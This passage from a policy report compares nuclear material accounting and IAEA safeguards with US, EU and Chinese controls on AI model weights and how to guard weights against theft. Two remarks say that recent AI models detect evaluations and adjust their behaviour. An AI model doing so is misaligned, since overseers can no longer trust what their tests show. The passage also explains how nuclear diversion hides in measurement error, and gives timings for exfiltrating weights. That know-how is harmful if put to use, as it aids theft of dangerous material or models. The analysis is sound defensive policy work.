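These errors grow with the size of the plant. Suppose everything in the example were 100 times larger, with an opening stock of 10 tonnes and instruments accurate to 0.1%. The plant would still comply with the 0.1% accuracy rule, but the standard error would be about 15 kilograms and the three-error alarm would sound at about 44 kilograms. Someone could remove 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb, and have roughly a nine in ten chance of not triggering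 the alarm.

The IAEA calls this trick "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The diverter removes material, reports the shortfall without falsifying any measurements, and relies on inspectors to blame it on measurement error. Few civilian plants handle HEU by the tonne, so in practice the worry is greatest at large plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel.

One remedy is to draw up many small balances instead of one large one, because a loss too small to notice in the whole plant's accounts may be obvious in those of one furnace. US Category I plants must monitor each stage of processing separately and investigate any discrepancy that exceeds both three standard errors and 25 grams.

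Another approach is to count items wherever possible. If the uranium is in sealed, numbered items, the difference between the records and the count should be exactly zero, and one missing item is a problem however many there are. In March 2026, Japan sent the United States 1.7 tonnes of uranium in more than 18,000 small coated plates, according to *DNN Sentinel* (2026), a newsletter from the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Counting the plates would be tedious, but there would be no measurement error. Counting only works while the seals and casings are intact, so plants must also check samples of their sealed items for tampering.

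### When the government is the suspect

US domestic rules aim to stop thieves. The IAEA has to allow for the possibility that the government, which licenses the plant and commands the police, is itself diverting the material, so its safeguards use national accounts only as a starting point. Each state declares its nuclear material and reports every change, and inspectors compare those reports with the plant's records and their own measurements.

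Inspectors can't be everywhere, so they leave seals and cameras behind. Some IAEA seals have a fibre-optic loop and a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening. Others are simple one-use devices with individual markings that are hard to copy. Both kinds show whether someone has opened a container, although they can't prevent it. If a seal is intact, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. Cameras cover the periods between visits. They are much cheaper to install if designers plan for them, since NNSA estimates that drilling a hole in the wall of a nuclear facility for an IAEA camera could cost more than $100,000.

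Inspectors try not to miss a "significant quantity", which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU or 8 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA defines it as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that people often wrongly describe it as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Energy Department uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because its assumptions about who might be building the weapon differ from the IAEA's.

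Suppose a store has 200 sealed containers with 1 kilogram of uranium-235 in each. A state would have to empty 25 of them to get a significant quantity. The IAEA's formula for the number of containers to check is:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, D is the number the state would have to empty, and β is the risk inspectors will accept of missing the diversion. With N = 200, D = 25 and β = 0.1, the result is 17.6, so inspectors who choose 18 containers at random have about a 90% chance of opening at least one empty one. A state could avoid this by taking an eighth of the material from every container. All 200 would then be short, but they would pass a quick check that only confirmed the presence of uranium. Inspectors therefore measure some items roughly and a smaller number very precisely.

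Inspectors also have very little time to detect a diversion of HEU metal. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the diverted material into weapon parts. The IAEA estimates this at 7 to 10 days for HEU metal, one to three weeks for pure HEU compounds, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else.

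The significant quantity therefore helps determine the IAEA's budget. Moore argues that if the agency halved the figure for plutonium, it would have to inspect about twice as often. He thinks its member states already underfund it, so a technical question about bomb physics has become a political question about money. Anyone who sets a similar threshold for AI should expect the same budget pressure.

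Safeguards also have a large gap. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States accept safeguards only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements that also let them withdraw material. India, Israel and Pakistan accept them only for specified items. Safeguards don't cover the HEU in existing weapons. Where the IAEA does inspect, it can report a diversion but has no force of its own to prevent one.

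### Diluting the problem

These controls can be relaxed after an operator down-blends HEU, which means mixing it with natural or depleted uranium until the share of uranium-235 is too small for a practical weapon. NNSA down-blends HEU that the US military no longer needs and supplies the product to companies developing new reactors. Most of that fuel is just under 20% uranium-235 and is called high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU.

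Mixing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 93% with about 3.8 kilograms of natural uranium gives 4.8 kilograms at 19.75%. Diluting the same kilogram to 4.5%, which suits an ordinary power reactor, would take about 23 kilograms of natural uranium. All of the uranium-235 is still in the mixture, but nobody can separate it again without an enrichment plant.

Down-blending immediately reduces a company's legal duties. A company holding 10 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU is in Category I. Blending the material down to 19.75% moves the company to Category II, and blending it to 4.5% moves it to Category III. It can then dismiss the armed response team, but it still needs a licence and must keep accounts. The IAEA's significant quantity also rises from 25 to 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Diluting lithium-6 would reduce the duties much less, because the export list covers lithium until its lithium-6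 content falls to the natural level.

Experts disagree about how far to dilute highly enriched uranium. Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade goes into the early stages, so a state that starts from 19.75% has far less left to do than one that starts from natural uranium. Moore was responding to an article by Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who argues that HALEU is itself a proliferation concern. If Lyman is right, uranium enriched to just below 20% needs tighter control than it gets now, and only dilution to a lower enrichment would justify relaxing the rules.

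### Conserved and measurable

This accounting depends on two physical facts. The first is that material is conserved. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a sealed drum of it will contain practically the same amount next year. A reactor consumes uranium-235, but engineers can calculate how much. When Japan shipped its 1.7 tonnes to the United States, Japan had 1.7 tonnes less. The sum in the worked example depends on this fact, which does not hold for a file because people can copy it.

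Even some methods of cheating depend on conservation. The IAEA worries that a state might take uranium from one plant and then "borrow" a replacement from another while inspectors are visiting. The IAEA counters this by inspecting both plants at the same time, which works because the borrowed uranium cannot be in two places at once.

Inspectors can also measure the material. They can weigh a container and, without breaking the seal, identify uranium-235 from its gamma rays. For greater precision, they can send a small sample to the IAEA's laboratories in Austria. The result does not depend on the owner's honesty, provided that the inspectors control the instruments and choose the samples. Uranium also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but Rost notes that recent AI models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour.

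Conservation and measurement help only with material that inspectors know about. If a state builds a secret enrichment plant, the HEU made there never enters the accounts, and every declared stock can still balance. The IAEA looks for such plants, for instance, by wiping surfaces at declared sites and testing the dust for traces of uranium that should not be there. In countries that have signed an agreement called an additional protocol, inspectors have much greater access to places and information.

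## What controls on model weights have governments proposed?

The United States has written the most detailed licensing rule for model weights so far but has never enforced it. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which put the weights of the most capable models on the same control list as enriched lithium. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary agreements, while members of Congress have proposed stricter laws. Most of the bills would control a model's release to the public, whereas the 2025 rule controlled its transfer to particular companies abroad.

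### A licence for weights

The rule created entry 4E091, which covers the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (individual additions or multiplications). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, estimates that this was about twice the computation used to train the most advanced models at the time, so no existing model was affected.

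Above that threshold, a company needed a licence to send the weights to any country, to move them between two foreign countries, or to transfer them to a new holder within a foreign country. The lithium entry is much looser.

| | Enriched lithium (1C233) | Model weights (4E091) |
|---|---|---|
| Listed as | A material | Technology |
| Control starts at | Any enrichment above the natural level | 10²⁶ training operations |
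| Reasons for control | Nuclear non-proliferation, anti-terrorism | Regional stability, anti-terrorism |
| Friendly countries | Most Nuclear Suppliers Group members need no licence | Licence needed everywhere, with an exception for companies from 19 places |
| Published items | Does not arise | Exempt |

The Bureau gave two reasons for being so strict. A single leak could do extreme damage, because a terrorist group that obtained the weights might keep the model's full abilities permanently. Leaks were also more likely than with chips, since stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". The officials who wrote the rule understood how easily weights can be copied, so they limited who could have a copy in the first place.

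The rule did not require a licence to train a model in the United States or to keep its weights there. It also placed no new limits on remote access, so a customer in a country that could not receive the weights could still use the model through an API. The Bureau wanted foreign users to benefit from advanced models without obtaining the weights.

Most of the rule's text concerned chips. Training a model above the threshold takes thousands of advanced chips, so the Bureau also required licences for those chips worldwide and set quotas for most countries. The standard quota for 2025 to 2027 was equivalent to roughly 50,000 high-end chips per country, according to Perkins Coie. The two controls were meant to ensure that a country that could not import the weights would also struggle to produce its own.

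### Counting the operations

A regulator can weigh lithium and measure its enrichment, but nobody can read the number of training operations off a file of weights. The developer has to work it out from its own records. The rule's technical notes explain how, using a simple network in which every weight is used for every piece of data. Each piece of data takes about two operations per weight to produce an output and four more to work out the corrections. For N weights and D pieces of data:

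operations = 6 × N × D

Training a model with 1 trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens (short fragments of text) takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations, 10% below the threshold. Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, which lowers the count. Fine-tuning raises it, because the rule covers all training, not just the first stage.

Developers also train models on text written by other models, and the rule accounted for this. Suppose that 2 trillion of those tokens were unpublished text from the developer's older closed model, which has 500 billion weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Because more than a tenth of the new model's training would then rely on data from a single model, the developer would have to add the operations used to write that text to the new model's total. The developer would also have to add the operations used to train the older model, because that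 model's weights are unpublished.

| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the new model | 9.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Writing 2 trillion tokens | 0.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Training the older model | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 12.2 × 10²⁵ |

The total is 1.22 × 10²⁶, so the new model needs a licence. Without this provision, a company could use a large controlled model to train a smaller one and then export the smaller one without a licence. The provision depends on companies keeping honest records of where their training data came from, which outsiders would find hard to check.

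The Bureau called the number of operations a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures if they became available.

### Open models and the moving line

The biggest exemption was for published weights. A US company needed a licence to send a controlled model to a customer in Zurich, but not to publish the same model openly online. This follows a general principle of US export law, which does not control published technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines contain a similar exemption.

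The Bureau also defended the exemption by arguing that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now", and it promised to keep watching. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It said open weights helped small research groups, including those working on AI safety, and small companies such as developers of translation software.

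A company could also download an open model, train it further and keep the result private without coming under the entry, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher.

Another exemption could raise the threshold as published models improved. The entry did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. For example, if matching that published model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt, although it was well above the original threshold. Exporters could use official guidance to judge for themselves whether a model was exempt, or ask the Bureau for a ruling.

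The reasoning is sensible, since there is little reason to steal a model weaker than one you can download. But it meant that a foreign company could loosen US controls by publishing its own weights. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro might well have freed some closed US models from the controls. The lithium entry has no equivalent, so US exporters would still need licences even if a foreign supplier gave enriched lithium away.

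### Who could receive the weights

The rule had one exception for weights, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It was open to companies headquartered in the United States or in one of 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. If a company had a parent, the parent also had to be based in one of these places.

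Whether a company needed a licence depended mainly on where it was based and much less on where it stored the weights. A French company could have stored controlled weights in Brazil without a licence if the building was secure enough. A Brazilian company would have needed a licence to use the same building, and its application would have faced a presumption of denial. Nobody could have used the licence exception to store weights in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China, Russia and Iran.

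This list is far shorter than the membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Poland and Switzerland belong to the Group, so a fusion company in either country could normally buy US lithium-6 without a licence, but an AI company there would probably have been refused controlled weights. The Bureau chose places whose governments took steps to stop diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests, but the list included only some members of the European Union, which has a single market.

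The 2025 rule set security conditions for the building where the weights were stored. Perkins Coie describes them as basic protection for chips and data, cybersecurity measures specific to AI, and standards for vetting staff. Companies had until January 2026 to comply, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. These conditions resemble the rules for HEU more than any other part of the rule does, because they concern how the holder guards the item and not only who the holder is. However, they applied to copies held abroad and not to the original in the United States.

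US law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export". An AI laboratory in San Francisco might therefore have needed a licence before an Indian engineer could work with its weights, but the rule exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies from the listed places. In US export law, that term also covers contract staff who work for the company long term, full time and exclusively.

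### Weights trained in other countries

Under the rule, the Bureau also claimed authority over models that no American had trained. If a developer abroad used chips subject to US export controls, the resulting weights came under US law wherever they went. The Bureau used a "foreign direct product rule", which normally covers goods made with US technology or equipment, and treated the weights as goods produced by the data centre.

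For example, suppose a French company trained a model above the threshold in Paris on Nvidia chips, and an Indian bank wanted its own copy. The French company would have had to apply for a US license, which would probably have been denied. It could not have avoided this requirement by fine-tuning the model or storing each weight with fewer bits, since the rule also covered modified versions.

This was a bold claim, but it rested on a real advantage, since hardly anyone could train a model of that size without controlled chips. The claim loses that basis if developers abroad switch to chips outside US control.

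Cloud companies had duties as well. If the American subsidiary of a company based outside the listed places trained a controlled model on chips rented from a US provider, the provider was expected to ask whether the subsidiary meant to send the weights abroad. A provider that ignored warning signs risked being accused of aiding an illegal export. The Bureau could therefore rely on a few large companies to watch for transfers that customs officers would not see.

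### Unenforced but not repealed

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The announcement did not legally rescind the rule, although many accounts, including one from the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, describe the rule as rescinded. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and that Commerce had only begun the process of removing it.

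GAO also decided that the announcement was itself a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concludes that the 2025 rule remains legally in force and that no valid act excuses companies from following it.

Commerce made one attempt at a formal repeal, sending the White House a final rule in February 2026 that was due to rescind parts of the framework. It withdrew the rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In its May decision, GAO said it knew of no steps towards repeal, perhaps because Commerce had answered its questions in January, before it sent the rule. There appears to have been no repeal since.

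Several leading models have probably passed 10²⁶ training operations since the rule came out, so exporting their weights without a licence may well violate it, although nobody enforces it. A future administration could start enforcing it without writing a new rule.

### A voluntary review

President Trump set out his own approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks rather than the number of operations used to train it.

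Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government can help choose. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes this as 30 days before public release, but trusted partners may get a model well before the public does.

The order creates no licensing requirement, and one clause states that this part of it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticised the order for leaving companies free to release models.

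In practice, refusing may be difficult. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, a restriction it lifted on 30 June. HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, argues that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out of a review that is voluntary on paper. If so, US developers already face something like a licence, but without the published criteria, deadlines or right of appeal that a formal scheme could provide.

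### What Congress could require

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier models, none of which had become law. The news site Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on whether developers must seek permission in advance.

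Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest proposal for a release licence because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. It would let the government stop a model it considered dangerous, but it would not generally require developers to get permission.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which is the draft's closest measure to a control on training. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, a long time given how fast developers release new models.

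A fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes beyond licensing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the bill would cover existing systems. A ban needs a clear definition even more than a licence does, because under a ban no official can make an exception for a harmless case.

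The Commerce Department could also act without Congress. One suggestion is to list models under 0Y521, the temporary category it used for tritium targets and, in January 2020, for software that helps neural networks identify objects in satellite images. A listing would require a license for transfers abroad and could take effect immediately. But the same one-year deadline for an international proposal would apply, and the obvious group for computing, the Wassenaar Arrangement, does not include China. Agreement on tritium targets was more useful because both Russia and China belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

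| Measure | What it would license | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 rule | Transfer abroad | In the regulations, unenforced |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; review is voluntary | In force |
| MONITOR Act | Public release | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing in general; government could block a model | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Nothing in general; government could block a model and limit growth in capabilities | Discussion draft |
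| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nothing; it would prohibit development | Proposed |
| Listing under 0Y521 | Transfer abroad | Suggested |

None of these proposals would clearly require a licence just to possess weights, as US law does for HEU. A developer could train a dangerous model and keep it on its own servers without releasing or exporting anything. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators might notice such a model, but a release licence alone would not get it examined or protect it from theft.

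### Europe and China

The European Union and China both have rules that affect model weights, but neither appears to license them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US figure. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. The Commission does not approve models in advance, but it can later require a developer to restrict or withdraw one.

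These duties also apply to open-weight models above the threshold. Their developers can assess them before publication, but protecting the weights from theft becomes pointless once anyone can download them.

China regulates AI services more than model weights. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. For those services, the process works much like a licence. It exempts developers who do not offer their model to the public in China, and it has not prevented Chinese companies from publishing some of the world's most capable open weights. China also restricts exports of certain AI technologies, including some for speech recognition and personalised recommendations, so it already has a legal means of controlling weights if it chooses to.

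### The case for licensing

Supporters want a decision before release because nobody can undo a release. If a company sells a faulty car, a regulator can order a recall and courts can award damages. Neither remedy works well for published weights, because the developer cannot retrieve the copies and the harm may far exceed what it could pay. The same is true of weights stolen after a transfer, which is why the Bureau's officials emphasize preventing the first leak.

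A licence also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows far more about its model than any official does. The MONITOR Act would make the developer wait for the government's answer, whereas a power to block, such as the FRONTIER Act's, relies on the government to notice the danger and act in time.

Some of the companies that would need licences have called for licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which HSF Kramer describes as a call for more government regulation to block the unsafe public release of powerful models.

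Anthropic's conduct shows why a company might want licensing. In April 2026, it judged its model Mythos too dangerous for public release and gave access only to the government and a few dozen trusted organisations. A less cautious competitor could have released a similar model and taken the customers, but a licensing requirement would have bound both companies.

Self-interest could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic would support licensing. They mainly sell access to closed models, while a release licence would weigh most heavily on developers that publish their weights. Large firms can also afford lawyers and months of testing, which small firms often cannot. This is a reason to look closely at any scheme OpenAI or Anthropic designs, but it does not weaken the argument about irreversible harm.

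### Why a licence might fit badly

A licence needs a standard that the applicant can meet. When the NRC reviewed the Paducah enrichment plant, its engineers could calculate whether the equipment was safe and how much material it would hold. No comparable calculation exists for a frontier model. Evaluators can try many dangerous requests, but they may miss the one that produces dangerous behaviour, and some models can detect when they are being tested. A regulator could therefore approve a dangerous model in good faith, and the approval might make customers less careful.

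Supporters can reply that if nobody can show a model is safe, that is a reason to hold it back. The main disagreement is probably over how to treat this uncertainty. People who expect catastrophic misuse want uncertainty to count against the developer, while people who expect mostly ordinary harms see a licence with no achievable standard as effectively a ban. President Trump takes the second view in his order, refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

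Speed is another difficulty. Moonshot published a successor to Kimi K3 within four months, so several generations of models would have come out during a review as long as Paducah's 16 months. The executive order's 30 days suit the industry's pace better, but they leave little time to study a system that its own developers do not fully understand.

Models also have far more uses than enrichment plants. The same weights can help a company find and fix a software flaw or help a criminal find and exploit one. A regulator that licenses one version of a model knows little about what people will make from it, because users can later train it further or connect it to new tools, and it may then do things the regulator never tested.

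The 2025 rule drew more practical complaints. According to the United States Studies Centre, industry, experts and allied governments criticised its vague language, limited enforceability, and possible harm to innovation and cooperation. Exporters would have struggled with parts of the rule. For instance, its introduction allows 2 × 10²⁵ extra operations on an open model, while the entry itself allows 2.5 × 10²⁵. In the United States, requiring a licence to publish model weights would also invite a constitutional challenge on free-speech grounds.

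These objections are stronger against some kinds of licence than others. The lack of a good safety test is most damaging for a release licence, because the decision depends entirely on what the model might do in anyone's hands. Officials licensing a transfer mainly need to judge the recipient and its security, as they already do for buyers of lithium-6. A possession licence would need even less knowledge of the model. Officials could require guards, vetted staff and secure servers for any model above a threshold, and inspect these safeguards, without predicting how the model would behave.

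## Can a file that copies perfectly be kept in custody?

A licence to possess model weights would require the holder to keep them in custody, meaning continuous, accountable control over where they are and who can reach them. A developer can protect a file with many of the methods that protect highly enriched uranium, including vetted staff, locked rooms and rules against working alone. But if those methods fail, an inventory can reveal the theft of uranium but not of weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

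### The books always balance

Suppose a developer keeps a register of every authorised copy of a model. It starts the half-year with 40 copies, makes 12 for a new data centre and deletes 7 from old machines, so the register shows 45. Auditors visit every site and find 45.

40 + 12 − 7 − 45 = 0

Suppose an engineer copied the weights onto a private drive in March. The auditors still find 45 copies and the balance is still zero, so more careful counting would not reveal the theft. At a fuel plant, a theft does change the balance, although the balance can be hard to interpret.

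Auditors can measure a file far more accurately than they can measure uranium. They can run it through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the file changes. A matching fingerprint shows that the copy is complete and exact, with no measurement error to allow for. Accounting fails to detect the theft of a file only because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

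The fingerprint is not much use for tracing the stolen copy either, because it changes if anyone trains the model a little further or stores each weight with fewer bits.

Inspecting the sites a company declares cannot prove that no other copy of the weights exists. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with secret enrichment plants, but a plant is much harder to hide than a portable drive holding a copy of Kimi K3.

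A running model is harder to hide than a stored one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that policymakers focus on computing hardware because outsiders can detect, measure and restrict access to it much more easily than they can with trained models. Large data centres use a lot of power, and infrared imaging can reveal their heat. However, power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and they reveal even less about whose model is running, so inspectors might find the building without knowing that it contained stolen weights.

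Returning weights is no easier to verify. A country that ships its uranium abroad no longer has it. But if a regulator revoked a company's licence to hold certain weights, the company could delete them in front of an inspector and keep a copy elsewhere. The regulator would be relying on the company's promise that it had kept no copies, much as nuclear suppliers rely on a buyer's promise not to misuse a "replica".

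### What a developer can count

A developer can instead count the things a thief would need to use, or would disturb, on the way to the weights.

| What to count | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Machines allowed to hold the weights | A missing, extra or altered machine | Copying from a machine that stays in place |
| Decryption keys | An unapproved person or machine using a key | Copying after decryption |
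| Access events | Someone opening the weights without a good reason | Anything the system failed to log |
| Data leaving the network | A transfer larger than the service needs | A drive that someone carries out |

Machines are the easiest to treat like nuclear material, because a chip can be in only one place, but there may be many of them. If each copy of a one-terabyte model fills an eight-chip machine, a company that serves customers from 16,000 chips has 2,000 copies loaded at once. A plant can lock HEU in a vault when nobody is processing it, but a popular model is in use all day.

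Some developers may not have a complete register of copies, even if none has been stolen. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, but expects developers to confine them increasingly to data centres.

Seals would be less useful for model weights than they are for uranium. Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI should be tamper-evident, like the IAEA's seals, because making it tamper-proof is unrealistic. An IAEA inspector who finds a broken seal on a drum can measure the uranium again to learn whether any is missing. But copying a file leaves the original intact, so a security officer who finds a broken seal on a server can't rule out a copy by checking the file and has to assume that someone made one.

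A plant that loses its paperwork can weigh its uranium again, but nobody can go back and observe an access event that the system failed to record. Anthropic had a similar failure in its misuse controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's own report. For eleven months, a setting switched off both the filters for biological misuse on traffic from the firms that supply human feedback and the record of what those filters would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the traffic and found no worrying misuse, but it could do so only because it had kept the transcripts.

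### Buying time with slow connections

The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

| Outgoing speed | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
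| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

At 100 megabits per second, a security team would have most of a day to notice the transfer and cut the connection, but at 10 gigabits only an automatic system could react in time. These times are upper limits, because a thief may be able to compress the weights first (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026).

Turning HEU metal into weapon parts takes a week or more, so inspectors who discover a diversion on the second day can still raise the alarm in time. But someone who has all of a model's weights and suitable hardware can use the model immediately, so the theft has to be detected during the transfer.

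*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, gives the basic argument for capping outgoing traffic. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. The defender doesn't need to know how the attacker got in, which is a rare advantage in computer security.

But a data centre still has to send customers their answers. If it generates a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, that is 32 megabits per second of legitimate traffic. At that capacity, a thief using the whole connection could copy out a terabyte in about three days, but customers would stop getting replies. Using only a spare 1% of the capacity would take about 290 days.

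Compression helps the defender because text generally compresses better than weights. If the data centre compressed its replies to a quarter of their size, it could cut the cap to 8 megabits per second. The patient thief would then need more than three years to steal the weights, and by then the model would be badly out of date. A service that generates video would need a much higher cap and would get much less protection.

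The roughly 30 specialists whom RAND, a US research institute, interviewed for its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) disagreed strongly about such caps. Some thought a cap would be very useful and do little harm to legitimate use, while others thought it would be ineffective and do serious harm. The arithmetic suggests that both could be right about different services, since the result depends on how much data customers need and how closely the operator can match the cap to that amount.

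A cap also works only because weights are bulky. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers, but RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of the techniques for building better models can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### Moving the scarcity into a key

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a short number, can restore it. A thief who copies encrypted weights without the key has a terabyte of useless data, so the developer can worry less about how many encrypted copies exist and concentrate on guarding the key.

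A key is also a file, though, and it copies just as perfectly. A traffic cap would not stop someone from sending a key out, because a typical key is only 256 bits long and takes less than three millionths of a second to send at 100 megabits per second.

Developers keep encryption keys in a hardware security module, a device that creates a key internally and is built never to reveal it. Other machines must send a request to the module to decrypt data or to pass the key in protected form to an approved chip. The chip must first prove its identity and show what software it is running, a process called attestation. If the module works as designed, its key exists only where the developer has allowed it, and the developer can lock up, count or destroy the module.

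Encrypting the weights restores much of the scarcity that the file lacks. If a developer destroys every copy of the key, every encrypted copy of the weights becomes useless at once, including any stolen ones. For weights that nobody has decrypted, this is about as close as a developer can get to a recall. It resembles down-blending HEU, but reversing down-blending requires an enrichment plant, while a thief who has a copy of the key can decrypt the weights almost immediately.

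The developer can also split a key so that no single person can use it. Suppose the key is the number 7, and the developer draws the line y = 7 + 3x. One custodian gets the point (1, 10), another gets (2, 13) and a third gets (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one custodian alone cannot work out the key. Real systems apply the same principle with very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic.

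The third custodian is a precaution against loss. A developer that loses its only key loses a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so companies want backups, but each backup can also be stolen. RAND's strictest security level rules out any alternative way of recovering a key, which few businesses would accept for their most valuable asset.

Encrypted copies are also safe only as long as the encryption holds. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that on 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency called recent discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. The discoveries are undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell which systems are at risk. The agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and they could do the same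 with encrypted weights.

### Weights must be readable to run

A chip has to multiply its inputs by the actual weights, so the weights must be decrypted at some point. Methods exist for computing on data while it stays encrypted, but they are far too slow for a model of this size. Someone could therefore, in principle, read the weights on any machine that runs the model for customers.

The best available remedy is confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot inspect. RAND's specialists overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for commercial use with AI models.

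Hardware protection has improved since then but still has gaps. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with security staff from several AI companies, calls for AI chips that decrypt weights only internally and encrypt anything they send out. The draft reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's ordinary processor for part of this protection, and that chip makers do not promise their hardware will withstand a physical attack. Current chips also cannot stop a person from combining several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would release. New hardware features take years to develop, so companies that want them have to ask chip makers now.

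Employees are a harder problem, because some of them need access to the weights to do their jobs. Some of RAND's specialists insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. As a compromise, RAND suggests giving researchers software that lets them query the model but not copy the file, which would allow far more people to study a model without increasing the number who could copy it.

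The definition of an insider is also unclear. Anthropic's safety policy has defined a "sophisticated insider" partly as someone who has standing access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Critics have argued that, read literally, this could include hundreds of people at the cloud companies whose machines run Anthropic's models.

Even perfect custody of the file would not stop a competitor from training its own model on the answers that the original gives to customers. In September 2026, US security agencies warned that Chinese companies were doing this, as Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*.

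### RAND's five levels

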